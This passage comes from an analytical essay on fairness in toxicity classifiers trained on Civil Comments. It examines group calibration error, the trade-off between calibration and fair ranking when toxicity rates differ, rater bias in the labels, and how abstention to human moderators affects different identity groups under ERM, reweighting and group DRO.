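The rise in background ECE from 0.010 to 0.118 under group DRO is also far too large to be sampling noise. It is less certain that group DRO's ECE is equal between groups. For Jewish people, the interval for the gap runs from −0.024 to +0.122, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one almost as large as ERM's estimate.

### Fairer comparisons between groups of different sizes

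Fairness researchers already knew about the small-sample bias when Surana's study appeared. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) warned that researchers could mistake a difference in sample size for a difference in calibration. In their simulations of well-calibrated and poorly calibrated models, ECE with 15 bins, the number Surana uses, was strongly biased in small samples, especially for the well-calibrated model. The documentation of *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, also describes ECE as ill-suited to comparing subgroups.

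*Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compares a model's calibration on a set of images of light skin with its calibration on a smaller random sample of the same set. Most calibration measures differed significantly between the two, but the differences disappeared when the samples were equally large. They may have disappeared partly because smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect.

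A developer could easily run a similar check on Surana's scores. For each identity group, they could draw many random samples of background comments, each the same size as the group, and compute each sample's ECE. If the background's ECE averaged 0.08 in samples of 83, most of the apparent gap for Jewish people would disappear. But the background's scores may be more concentrated near zero, so matching the sample size would not remove every difference in noise.

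Changing the bins can also help. Surana says that other bins would change the ECEs but not which gaps are significant. This needs testing for the small ERM gaps, because more bins mean fewer comments in each, and so more noise. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing method for clinical models, computes each group's ECE with bins of equal width and again with bins containing equal numbers of cases, and reports whether the two results agree. Petersen and colleagues choose the number of bins from the data, require at least ten cases in each, and subtract the estimated bias from the squared errors. In their simulations, this combination was less biased than adaptive bins or bias correction alone.

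Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead estimate the true error that would, on average, produce the measured one after folding. Their most effective version shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor. In simulations with perfectly calibrated models, it reduced the average measured error from 0.0245 to 0.0083 with one common smoothing method. It can overcorrect when a model is miscalibrated, so it would suit ERM's small gaps better than the large gaps under reweighting.

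*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure calibration without bins. The method sorts a group's comments by score, adds up the differences between labels and scores, and finds the range of scores where the total is furthest from zero. Random errors largely cancel in this total, while consistent errors accumulate. Dividing the total by the noise expected from a calibrated classifier makes groups of different sizes comparable. The result reflects the strength of the evidence as well as the size of the error, so a small group needs a larger error than a big one to get an equally high result.

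### Other measurements of ordinary training on Civil Comments

Studies of multicalibration (calibration in many overlapping groups at once) provide independent measurements. Theory also gives reasons to expect ordinary training to do fairly well. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that, under reasonable conditions, a classifier's departure from group calibration is limited by its excess loss compared with the best possible scores. A classifier close to that ideal must therefore be nearly calibrated in each group. Neither this result nor the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues guarantees that ordinary training gets that close.

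Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, trained DistilBERT on Civil Comments with the ordinary loss. Over three splits of the data, its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.021 overall and 0.065 in the worst group. They used 10 bins and included only groups that made up more than 0.5% of the dataset. A smoothed version of ECE, which does not depend on bins, was similar for the worst group, at 0.060. The two measures differed mainly in small groups in their experiments, and their agreement here suggests that the choice of bins had little influence.

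Part of this error was common to all comments. A standard correction that adjusted every group's scores in the same way reduced the worst group's ECE from 0.065 to 0.032. Hansen and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated how well ordinary training calibrates groups. Their evidence is strongest for tables of personal or financial data, where, on most datasets, multicalibration methods did not reduce the worst-group error of simple neural networks. On images and text, these methods helped in five of six experiments.

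Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, also trained DistilBERT on Civil Comments. Across eight identity groups, the worst smoothed ECE was 0.119, about twice the figure from Hansen and colleagues. A correction that used the identity labels reduced it to 0.025. Jin and colleagues conclude that ordinary training often does not achieve multicalibration on its own. The two studies differ in their groups and training details, and Jin and colleagues measured only one uncorrected model, so it is unclear why their errors differ.

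Surana's ERM model is in the same broad range. Its ECE was 0.087 for white people, and its highest value, 0.144 for Jewish people, comes from a group so small that Hansen and colleagues would have excluded it. Across the three studies, ordinary training on Civil Comments seems to give scores that are well calibrated overall but off by roughly 0.06 to 0.12 on average in the worst group. Surana's reweighted model did much worse, reaching an ECE of 0.257, but the error from ordinary training is still too large to ignore when a site sets a threshold.

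A common definition of multicalibration error, used for example in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026), also gives small groups little weight. Even an ECE of 0.144 on Surana's 83 comments about Jewish people would add at most 0.0006 to this error. A developer who wants reliable scores for such a group needs to measure its error separately, on many more than 83 comments.

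## Why fair ranking and calibration conflict when toxicity rates differ

In Surana's experiment, reweighting improved the ranking of harmless comments about all eight identities but worsened calibration for all eight. Some of this trade-off probably comes from how the network trained, but part of it is arithmetic. If toxicity is more common in one group of comments than in another, an imperfect classifier cannot be calibrated in both groups and also give them both the same average score for harmless comments and the same average score for toxic ones.

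### The proof

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove this for any yes-or-no outcome. Take a group with toxicity rate r, where harmless comments have an average score of x and toxic comments an average score of y. The average for the whole group is (1 − r) · x + r · y. If the classifier is calibrated, a share p of the comments scored p are toxic, so the group's average score must equal its toxicity rate:

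r = (1 − r) · x + r · y

Rearranging gives

x/(1 − y) = r/(1 − r)

The right side is the group's odds of toxicity. Two groups with the same x and y have the same left side, so they must have the same toxicity rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every harmless comment scores 0 and every toxic one scores 1. In that case x = 0 and y = 1, and the left side is undefined.

Suppose 8% of background comments and 28.4% of comments that mention gay people are toxic, and harmless comments have an average score of 0.05 in both groups. Calibration then requires toxic comments to average 0.43 in the background and 0.87 when they mention gay people. If toxic comments instead average 0.60 in both groups, harmless ones must average 0.03 in the background and 0.16 when they mention gay people.

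The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to scores from human moderators and from models trained with any objective. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which if all three conditions nearly hold, then either the groups' toxicity rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) derives an equation that links miscalibration, differences in average scores, the classifier's squared error and the difference in toxicity rates. The original theorem follows as a special case.

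A similar result holds for a site that only flags comments or leaves them up. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) relates four quantities: the toxicity rate (r), the share of harmless comments flagged (FPR), the share of toxic comments missed (FNR), and the share of flagged comments that are toxic (PPV).

FPR = r/(1 − r) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

If 70% of flagged comments are toxic in both groups and the site misses 40% of toxic comments in both, it must flag 2.2% of harmless background comments and 10.2% of harmless comments about gay people. Chouldechova derived the equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate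 for both races. Both were right, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones.

### From average scores to AUCs

The theorem is about average scores and does not apply exactly to AUCs. A classifier could give every background comment a score of 0.08 and predict perfectly for comments about gay people. It would be calibrated in both groups, and both cross-group AUCs would be 1, even though the toxicity rates differ and the background scores do not separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones. Calibration does conflict with fair AUCs in more ordinary cases, where the text gives about equally good evidence in both groups.

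A simple model shows how large the conflict can be. Let the evidence in a comment's text be its log likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely that wording is in a toxic comment than in a harmless one from the same group. Suppose this evidence follows a normal distribution with variance 4 in both groups, averaging +2 for toxic comments and −2 for harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the logit of the true probability is the evidence plus the log odds of toxicity in the group, log(r/(1 − r)). That adds −2.44 in the background and −0.92 for comments about gay people. A perfectly calibrated classifier would give these averages:

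| Set | Average logit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Background, harmless | −4.44 | 0.05 |
| Background, toxic | −0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mentions gay people, harmless | −2.92 | 0.14 |
| Mentions gay people, toxic | +1.08 | 0.66 |

For two normal distributions with variance 4, the AUC is Φ(d/√8), where d is the distance between their averages and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

- **Subgroup AUC:** the distance is 1.08 + 2.92 = 4.00, so the AUC is Φ(1.41) = 0.92.
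- **BPSN AUC:** the distance is −0.44 + 2.92 = 2.48, so the AUC is Φ(0.88) = 0.81.
- **BNSP AUC:** the distance is 1.08 + 4.44 = 5.52, so the AUC is Φ(1.95) = 0.97.

This classifier makes the best possible use of the text and its scores are perfectly calibrated, yet it puts 19% of the BPSN pairs in the wrong order. We can remove the effect of the toxicity rates by lowering the logits of all comments about gay people by 1.52, the difference between the two groups' log odds. Both cross-group distances become 4, and all three AUCs are 0.92. But a comment about gay people with a 50% chance of being toxic now scores 0.18. The group's average score falls to 0.16 while 28.4% of its comments are still toxic, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.13. Raising the background's logits by 1.52 instead would have the same effect on the ranking but would make the background's scores miscalibrated.

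Surana's two fairness methods moved the AUCs in the same directions. Better evidence would reduce the conflict. If the evidence had a variance of 16 and averages of ±8, the calibrated classifier's BPSN AUC would be 0.995, and removing the rate difference would raise it only to 0.998.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a developer can sometimes keep calibration and equalise one of the two average scores, but only by making the classifier worse for the group where it does better. The method replaces the scores of some randomly chosen comments from that group with the group's toxicity rate, which preserves calibration because the rate is correct on average.

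In the model above, equalising the average score for toxic comments at 0.43 would mean ignoring the text of about 60% of comments about gay people and scoring them all 0.284. The average for harmless comments in the group would then rise from 0.14 to 0.22, when most people worried about bias would want it to fall. Equalising the average for harmless comments is impossible here, because even if every background comment scored 0.08, the harmless ones would still average less than 0.14. Pleiss and colleagues find their own method unsatisfactory, and suggest that it may be better to choose between calibration and equal error rates than to compromise.

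### How much of a low BPSN AUC calibration explains

People often take a low BPSN AUC as a sign that a classifier relies too much on identity words. One possible check, based on the model, is to estimate the BPSN AUC a calibrated classifier would have and count only the shortfall below that value as excess reliance.

The table below does this for four of Surana's groups, using the toxicity rates estimated in the previous section and assuming normally distributed evidence in every group. When the evidence has variance v and averages of ±v/2, the AUC within a group is Φ(√(v/2)), so each group's subgroup AUC under ERM determines its v. For the background, the table uses ERM's overall AUC of 0.94.

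| Comments that mention | Toxicity rate | BPSN, calibrated model | BPSN, measured under ERM | BPSN, model without rate difference | BPSN, measured under reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 0.89 | 0.880 | 0.92 | 0.940 |
| Muslims | 18% | 0.84 | 0.823 | 0.91 | 0.910 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 27% | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.91 | 0.917 |
| White people | 34% | 0.68 | 0.780 | 0.89 | 0.884 |

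For the first three groups, ERM's BPSN AUC is within about 0.02 of the value calibration alone would produce, which is roughly the size of the sampling error. For white people it is much higher than that value, so either ERM underestimated the toxicity of these comments or the normal distribution fits them badly. There is no clear evidence in any of the four groups that ERM relied on identity more than the labels justify. The high BNSP and low BPSN that Surana reads as a sign of bias would also appear in a perfectly calibrated classifier.

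The figures for reweighting are also close to the model's, which suggests that reweighting removed most of the effect of the toxicity rates from the ranking of harmless comments. BNSP AUC fell further than a shift in the scores would explain. The theorem does not imply this extra drop, and a better training method might avoid it.

The same calculation can show when a difference in toxicity rates doesn't explain a low BPSN AUC. On artificial sentences containing "homosexual", the first version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43, according to Borkan and colleagues. For a classifier that separates toxic from harmless sentences that well within the group, even the full rate difference in Civil Comments would lower BPSN AUC only to about 0.95. Nearly all of Perspective's shortfall was therefore unjustified, and better training could have removed it without harming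 calibration. An average over real comments can hide such mistakes, because a classifier may score some plainly harmless sentences far too high and still be about right on average for the group.

### The case for matching the labelled rates

People disagree about whether a classifier should use identity at all, even when it uses identity no more than the labels justify. Defenders of calibration argue that a score should mean the same thing whatever the comment is about. Kleinberg and colleagues, who take no side, note that otherwise anyone acting on the scores has a reason to treat equal scores differently depending on the group.

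*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unequal treatment. When groups have different distributions of risk, applying a single threshold to accurate scores will usually produce different error rates, a problem known as infra-marginality. A higher false positive rate might mean that a group faces a stricter threshold, or only that its base rate is higher. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) gives philosophical reasons against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

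The normal model shows the consequences for a site that removes comments scoring above 0.5. Of every 1,000 comments that mention gay people, 716 are harmless and 284 are toxic.

| | Harmless comments removed | Toxic comments left up |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | 51 | 84 |
| Scores without the rate difference | 9 | 167 |

Removing the rate difference leaves up 42 more harmless comments and 83 more toxic ones. The site would remove a comment about gay people only if it were at least 82% likely to be toxic, compared with 50% for other comments. Many of the people exposed to the additional abuse would be gay, so the change may not help the group it is meant to protect.

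The main reply is that people who write harmless comments should not get higher scores because of what other people write. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to justify equal averages, saying that people in the harmless class "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". This objection applies even if the labelled toxicity rates are accurate, which others doubt. Borkan and colleagues say the association between identity and toxicity may come from the mix of users on a site, the biases of the raters or the choice of comments to label.

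### Whether raters' biases explain the rates

Raters' attitudes affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found anti-Black posts (correlation −0.51). Black participants rated these posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). More conservative participants rated posts in African American English as more toxic than less conservative participants did. A second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, again linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

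These biases can raise or lower a group's labelled toxicity rate. Raters with racist beliefs would lower the rate for comments about Black people by excusing abuse, and could raise it for comments written by Black people. A high labelled rate is therefore not in itself a sign of prejudice against the group.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested how raters' identity affects their toxicity ratings. They took 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, a third chosen for mentioning African Americans and a third for mentioning LGBTQ people. Each comment received five ratings from each of three pools of raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither.

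Overall, the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.986 times those of the African American pool. The second difference was not statistically significant, and the first suggests that, if anything, LGBTQ raters found the comments slightly more toxic. On the logit scale, the larger difference is about 0.04, compared with the 1.5 that separates comments about gay people from the average comment. Biased rating alone could explain that gap only if more than 70% of the toxic labels on comments about gay people were wrong, after allowing for any abuse that raters missed. Nothing in this experiment suggests an error that large.

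The evidence has limits. The odds ratios cover all 25,500 comments, so they could understate a larger difference on the LGBTQ comments. Raters also had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions as the researchers expected. This may have excluded people with unusual standards, although the researchers left out ambiguous questions about the two communities.

Despite their overall agreement, the pools disagreed strongly about some comments. For about 12% of comments, the average ratings of the control pool and a specialised pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no difference. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. Another comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, and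 all the LGBTQ raters but none of the control raters called it toxic. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 largest disagreements, and with five raters per pool some of the differences are due to chance.

Shifting all of a group's scores cannot correct these disagreements because they go both ways, and the shift would lower the score of the second comment as well as the first. Correcting them requires different labels, which can also change the ranking. When Goyal and colleagues trained a separate model on each pool's labels, the LGBTQ pool's model had a higher BPSN AUC than the control model on artificial sentences containing "homosexual", "queer" and "muslim". The African American pool's model did better than the control model on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer".

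### Recent work on rater disagreement

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much a rater's group explains their ratings. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for comments whose ratings split into opposing camps and found that ethnicity and gender often helped explain the split. They also note that opposite disagreements cancel out when researchers combine comments, which may be why the overall differences between Goyal's pools are so small. But in the two datasets with only five or six ratings per comment, some splits did not match any possible grouping of the raters.

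Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, adjusted for some individuals rating everything more harshly than others. After this adjustment, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own in the two datasets they analysed in full. The wording mattered more, and its effect sometimes depended on who was reading. In one dataset, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. The number of national, religious and political groups named in a comment was also related to how offensive raters found it, and Maurer and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn to react to any text that mentions Muslims or Jews.

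Members of the affected group can also disagree about the labels. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and female raters to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was very low, at 0.06 for posts with the n-word, 0.15 for a slur against gay people and 0.21 for one against women. Only 21 people took part, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, and reclaimed slurs are an especially hard case.

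Together, these studies make it unlikely that biased rating explains most of the difference in toxicity rates, but they give good reason to distrust many individual labels. This is as much a problem for BPSN AUC as for calibration, since both depend on the same labels. A developer who gives up calibration because the labels are unreliable can't use those labels to show that the ranking has become fairer.

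The objection about sampling is stronger, because the 28.4% rate comes from a non-random sample of comments on news sites. It may be accurate for those sites but badly wrong elsewhere. On a forum where only 3% of comments about gay people are toxic, a comment that scores 0.50 using the news sites' rate would have a probability of about 0.07 of being toxic, if the wording is equally informative in both places. The defence of calibration therefore supports matching the rates on the site that uses the classifier, which its operators would have to measure using labelled comments from that site.

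They would also have to decide whose judgement the labels should represent. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts how different groups of raters would judge comments about different groups of people, rather than a single majority vote. A site could use these predictions to give more weight to the judgement of the people a comment is about. It could then calibrate its scores to those people's ratings, but the theorem would still apply wherever the resulting toxicity rates differed.

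## What happens when uncertain comments are left to human reviewers

Under abstention, also called selective classification, a site sends a moderator the comments on which the classifier is least confident (confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p). Coverage is the share of comments the classifier still decides, and a risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate on those comments changes as coverage falls. If confident decisions are more often right, the error rate falls too.

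The ten invented comments below show how abstention can help one group and not another. The site removes comments that score above 0.5.

| Comment | Score | Label | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.02 | Harmless | 0.98 | Right |
| Background | 0.95 | Toxic | 0.95 | Right |
| Background | 0.10 | Harmless | 0.90 | Right |
| Background | 0.60 | Harmless | 0.60 | Wrong |
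| Background | 0.45 | Toxic | 0.55 | Wrong |
| Mentions gay people | 0.97 | Harmless | 0.97 | Wrong |
| Mentions gay people | 0.04 | Toxic | 0.96 | Wrong |
| Mentions gay people | 0.08 | Harmless | 0.92 | Right |
| Mentions gay people | 0.30 | Harmless | 0.70 | Right |
| Mentions gay people | 0.65 | Toxic | 0.65 | Right |

Both groups start with two errors in five comments. The site now sends its least confident decisions to a moderator, first two and then four.

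| Coverage | Error, all comments | Error, background | Error, mentions gay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% | 0% | 40% |
| 60% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The moderator corrects both errors in the background group. In the other group, the moderator sees only decisions that were already right, and the two errors remain because the classifier made them with high confidence.

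### When abstention helps a group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this behaviour with a quantity called the margin. They put confidence on a logit scale, ½ · log(c/(1 − c)) for a confidence of c, which leaves the order of the comments unchanged. The margin is this value if the decision is right and minus this value if it is wrong. If the classifier abstains whenever the value is below a cut-off τ, its accuracy on the remaining comments is

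accuracy(τ) = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

Leaving uncertain comments to human reviewers removes the middle of the margin distribution, and the classifier's accuracy on the rest depends on how much of the distribution remains on each side. The table shows three groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy with τ = 1 | Coverage with τ = 1 |
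|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for symmetric distributions that are left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. As the classifier abstains more, accuracy steadily rises in a group that starts above 50% and steadily falls in a group that starts below. Normal distributions meet the condition, and so do equal mixtures of two normal distributions with the same spread.

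A group above 50% can still gain less than the others. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare the classifier with a group-agnostic reference, which keeps the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but picks them at random. At 60% coverage in the ten-comment example, the classifier keeps four of its six right decisions and two of its four wrong ones. On average, the reference would keep the same fractions within each group. For comments about gay people, that means two right decisions and one wrong one, an error rate of 33% compared with the classifier's 67%.

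The reference requires knowing which decisions are wrong, so it can't be used in practice. The standard it sets is modest but hard to meet. If the worst group's margins have the same log-concave distribution as everyone else's, only shifted towards error, abstention does no better than the reference for that group at any cut-off.

Jones and colleagues tested ordinary training on five datasets, grouping examples by their label and one other attribute. In every dataset, the worst group did worse than under the reference. For the celebrity photographs described earlier, accuracy on the worst group, blond men, fell as coverage fell, so the classifier's most confident decisions about them were its least reliable. On MultiNLI's sentence pairs, reducing coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On Civil Comments, worst-group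 accuracy rose slightly at some coverage levels and fell at others.

### Abstention under ordinary training

When Surana's ERM model leaves the least confident 30% of comments undecided, its overall error rate falls from 5.35% to 0.75%, so on that measure it seems to suit abstention very well. The other columns show how far each group's error rate exceeds the background's.

| Coverage | Overall error | Gap, white people | Gap, Muslims | Gap, women | Gap, men |
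|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +0.199 | +0.093 | +0.036 | +0.051 |
| 90% | 2.41% | +0.131 | +0.022 | +0.020 | +0.009 |
| 80% | 1.26% | +0.135 | +0.008 | +0.011 | −0.002 |
| 70% | 0.75% | +0.114 | +0.037 | +0.001 | −0.003 |

The gaps for women and men almost disappear, but comments about white people still have an error rate 11.4 percentage points above the background's. Surana concludes that abstention is itself unfair. Abstention does help this group, as the 50% rule predicts for a group with about 75% accuracy, but the group's error rate only halves, while the background's falls to roughly an eighth of its starting value.

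The overall error rate and the gaps imply a background error rate of about 4.6% at full coverage and 0.6% at 70%. At 70% coverage, the model keeps about 73% of its right decisions and 10% of its wrong ones. For comparison, the group-agnostic reference would keep the same proportions in every group.

| Comments that mention | Error, full coverage | Error, 70% coverage | Reference, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
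| White people | 25% | 12% | 4% |
| Muslims | 14% | 4% | 2% |
| Women | 8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Men | 10% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

Abstention therefore worked much worse for comments about white people than an even-handed rule would have. The differences for the other groups are only a few comments each, so they could be due to chance. Surana also writes that the error rate for comments about white people stays at or above 14% at every coverage level, which isn't quite consistent with a gap of 0.114 when the overall error is below 1%.

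Surana attributes the remaining gap to harmless comments with confidently high scores. Under ERM, missed abuse is a more likely cause. The comments that the classifier passes to reviewers as coverage falls from 80% to 70% have an error rate of about 5%. Since ERM is well calibrated overall, their confidence should be about 0.95, and the cut-off at 70% coverage should be slightly higher. But only one of the roughly 183 harmless comments about white people scores above 0.9. Surana does not say whether all groups share a cut-off. If they do, nearly all the remaining errors in this group must be toxic comments that score below 0.05. If each group instead keeps its own most confident 70%, the cut-off for comments about white people would be lower, and more false alarms could remain.

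### Confident false alarms after reweighting and group DRO

Harmless comments get very high scores much more often under the two fairness methods. The table shows the percentage of harmless comments that score above 0.9 and above 0.99 in the three groups for which Surana reports them.

| Harmless comments that mention | Above 0.9, ERM | Above 0.9, reweighted | Above 0.9, group DRO | Above 0.99, ERM | Above 0.99, reweighted | Above 0.99, group DRO |
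|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Muslims | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

Suppose a site automatically removes every comment that scores above 0.99. At these rates, out of 100,000 harmless comments about white people, it would remove none under ERM, 3,800 under reweighting and 3,300 under group DRO. With a threshold of 0.9, the numbers would be about 500, 10,400 and 9,300. No moderator would see these comments, because the classifier is confident about them.

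The rates above 0.99 come from only seven comments under reweighting and six under group DRO. A 95% confidence interval for reweighting runs from about 1,500 to 7,800 removals per 100,000, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1,600. Using the same threshold for all three models favours ERM, which may also score few toxic comments above 0.99. It would be fairer to compare the models at thresholds where each removes the same share of toxic comments, but Surana doesn't report how many toxic comments score above 0.99.

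Abstention still works for the reweighted model, although its error rate falls less steeply than ERM's. Under group DRO, the error rate rises as coverage falls, so the site would do better to let the classifier decide everything. Surana attributes this to the model's high calibration error (0.134 overall), but a badly calibrated model can still be more accurate when it is more confident. For example, moving every score halfway towards 0.5 would worsen the calibration without changing the order in which comments go to moderators.

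A shift towards "toxic" changes that order and may be part of the explanation. Suppose a site has 900 mildly worded comments, each with a 5% chance of being toxic, and 100 heated ones, each with a 60% chance. The table compares calibrated scores with the same scores after adding 1.4 to every logit.

| | Calibrated | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Score of mild comments | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Confidence for mild comments | 0.95 | 0.82 |
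| Score of heated comments | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Confidence for heated comments | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Error, 100% coverage | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Error, 50% coverage | 5% | 12% |
| Error, 10% coverage | 5% | 40% |

Both classifiers make the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but the shifted one is most confident about the heated comments, 40% of which are harmless. The site therefore sends reliable decisions to human reviewers and leaves the false alarms uncorrected. The shift produces an ECE of about 0.14, similar to Surana's overall figure for group DRO.

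This explanation is an inference, and a shift alone may not be enough to make the error rate rise as coverage falls. In the normal model from the previous section, with an AUC of 0.94 and a toxicity rate of 8%, a shift of 2 logits gives about the same calibration error as Surana measured in the background. But the error rate falls from about 10% at full coverage to 2% at 65%, because many harmless comments have such low scores that the model still confidently classifies them as harmless after the shift. For the error rate to rise instead, group DRO must also have removed most of the very low scores or given extra harmless comments very high scores. The 3.3% of harmless comments about white people that score above 0.99 suggest the latter, since a shift in the normal model would put almost none there.

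A single plot could test this explanation. At each coverage level, it would show the error rates for comments classified as toxic and as harmless, and each class's share of the remaining decisions. If the explanation is right, the share of "toxic" decisions should grow as coverage falls, and their errors should account for the rise in the overall error rate. If the errors are spread over both classes, something else is causing the rise. The evaluation may also contain a mistake, since this model's overall calibration error does not fit the group figures either.

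### Why earlier studies found that group DRO helped

Jones and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they trained with group DRO on the same five datasets. Average and worst-group accuracy rose as coverage fell, and the worst group did about as well as under the group-agnostic reference. Small gaps remained on the bird photographs and chest X-rays. On Civil Comments, accuracy rose only slowly in two of the four groups.

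A second study of Civil Comments supports them. In *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on BERT's outputs and compared comments that mention Christianity with other comments. They measured precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic. The precision gap between the groups, averaged over all coverage levels, was 0.026 under ordinary training and 0.013 under group DRO. Average accuracy over those levels rose from 0.888 to 0.944.

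The experiments of Jones and colleagues and Surana differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Jones and colleagues | Surana |
|---|---|---|
| Network | BERT | DistilBERT |
| Training comments | 269,038, all with identity labels | 160,000, most probably unchecked for identity |
| Training groups | Four, by toxicity and mention of Christianity | Toxicity combined with the first of many identities |
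| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005, falling to zero |
| Length of training | Best of three epochs by worst-group accuracy, which was the first | Two epochs |
| Error measured on | Toxic and harmless comments separately | Both together, for each identity |

Tuning may be the most important difference between the two studies. Jones and colleagues tried several settings and kept the model that did best on its worst group. Surana's run left most of the group weight on background comments. The studies also differed in group size. The smallest of the four groups used by Jones and colleagues had 2,446 training comments, while some of Surana's probably had fewer than 100.

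The choice of groups affects what counts as success. The worst group for Jones and colleagues tends to be toxic comments that mention Christianity, where an error means the classifier missed abuse. Higher toxicity scores reduce those errors, so a shift that creates false alarms on comments about Muslims or gay people could look like an improvement in their test. Their other groups would show some of these false alarms, but not which identities they affect.

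The studies conflict less than they seem to. Jones and colleagues argue that abstention treats groups evenly when the classifier is about equally accurate on all of them at full coverage, and their group DRO models came much closer to this than models trained with ERM. Surana's group DRO model did not, since its error gap for comments about white people was about as large as ERM's, so the theory gives no reason to expect its abstention to treat groups evenly. The theory also doesn't explain why the overall error rate rose, which probably has more to do with this run than with group DRO in general.

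### How much of the problem is in the labels

Mislabelled examples can make a good classifier look confidently wrong. To investigate the two Civil Comments groups that improved slowly under group DRO, Jones and colleagues removed test comments that 50% to 60% of raters had called toxic. The curves for those two groups then rose like those for the other groups. On MultiNLI, where accuracy fell in two groups at very low coverage, they read the 20 examples from those groups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 had the wrong label.

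The Civil Comments result is weaker evidence of label noise than it looks. Comments just above the threshold are the mildest ones labelled toxic, so removing them makes the toxic groups easier to classify even if their labels are correct. A more balanced test would also remove comments that 40% to 50% of raters called toxic, which are probably among the hardest non-toxic comments to classify.

Some of the comments labelled harmless among Surana's failures also look mislabelled. Of the five examples, one refers to "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville" and another says that someone "needs to taste trash himself". Many raters would call the second toxic, and perhaps the first. Both scored 0.99 under reweighting. If both belong in the toxic class, the number of harmless comments about white people scoring above 0.99 might fall from seven to five, or from 3.8% to about 2.8%. A toxic label is harder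 to defend for "His skin is white like the Clintons", which scored 0.91 under ERM and 0.99 under the other two methods.

The two doubtful comments attack racism, and their mentions of white people may not have raised their scores. Wang and Song found that language models also make errors on counter-speech, which quotes or condemns hateful language, but these errors are spread evenly across identity groups. Wang and Song attribute the errors to how the models treat quoted toxicity.

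Label noise cannot explain the differences between training methods, because all three of Surana's models were tested on the same labels. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between a classifier's performance and ideal abstention into irreducible label noise, the limits of the model, errors in ranking comments by confidence, sampling noise and problems in deployment. The label noise would be identical for the three models. It may limit how far any of them can reduce the error for comments about white people, but it does not explain why error rises only under group DRO.

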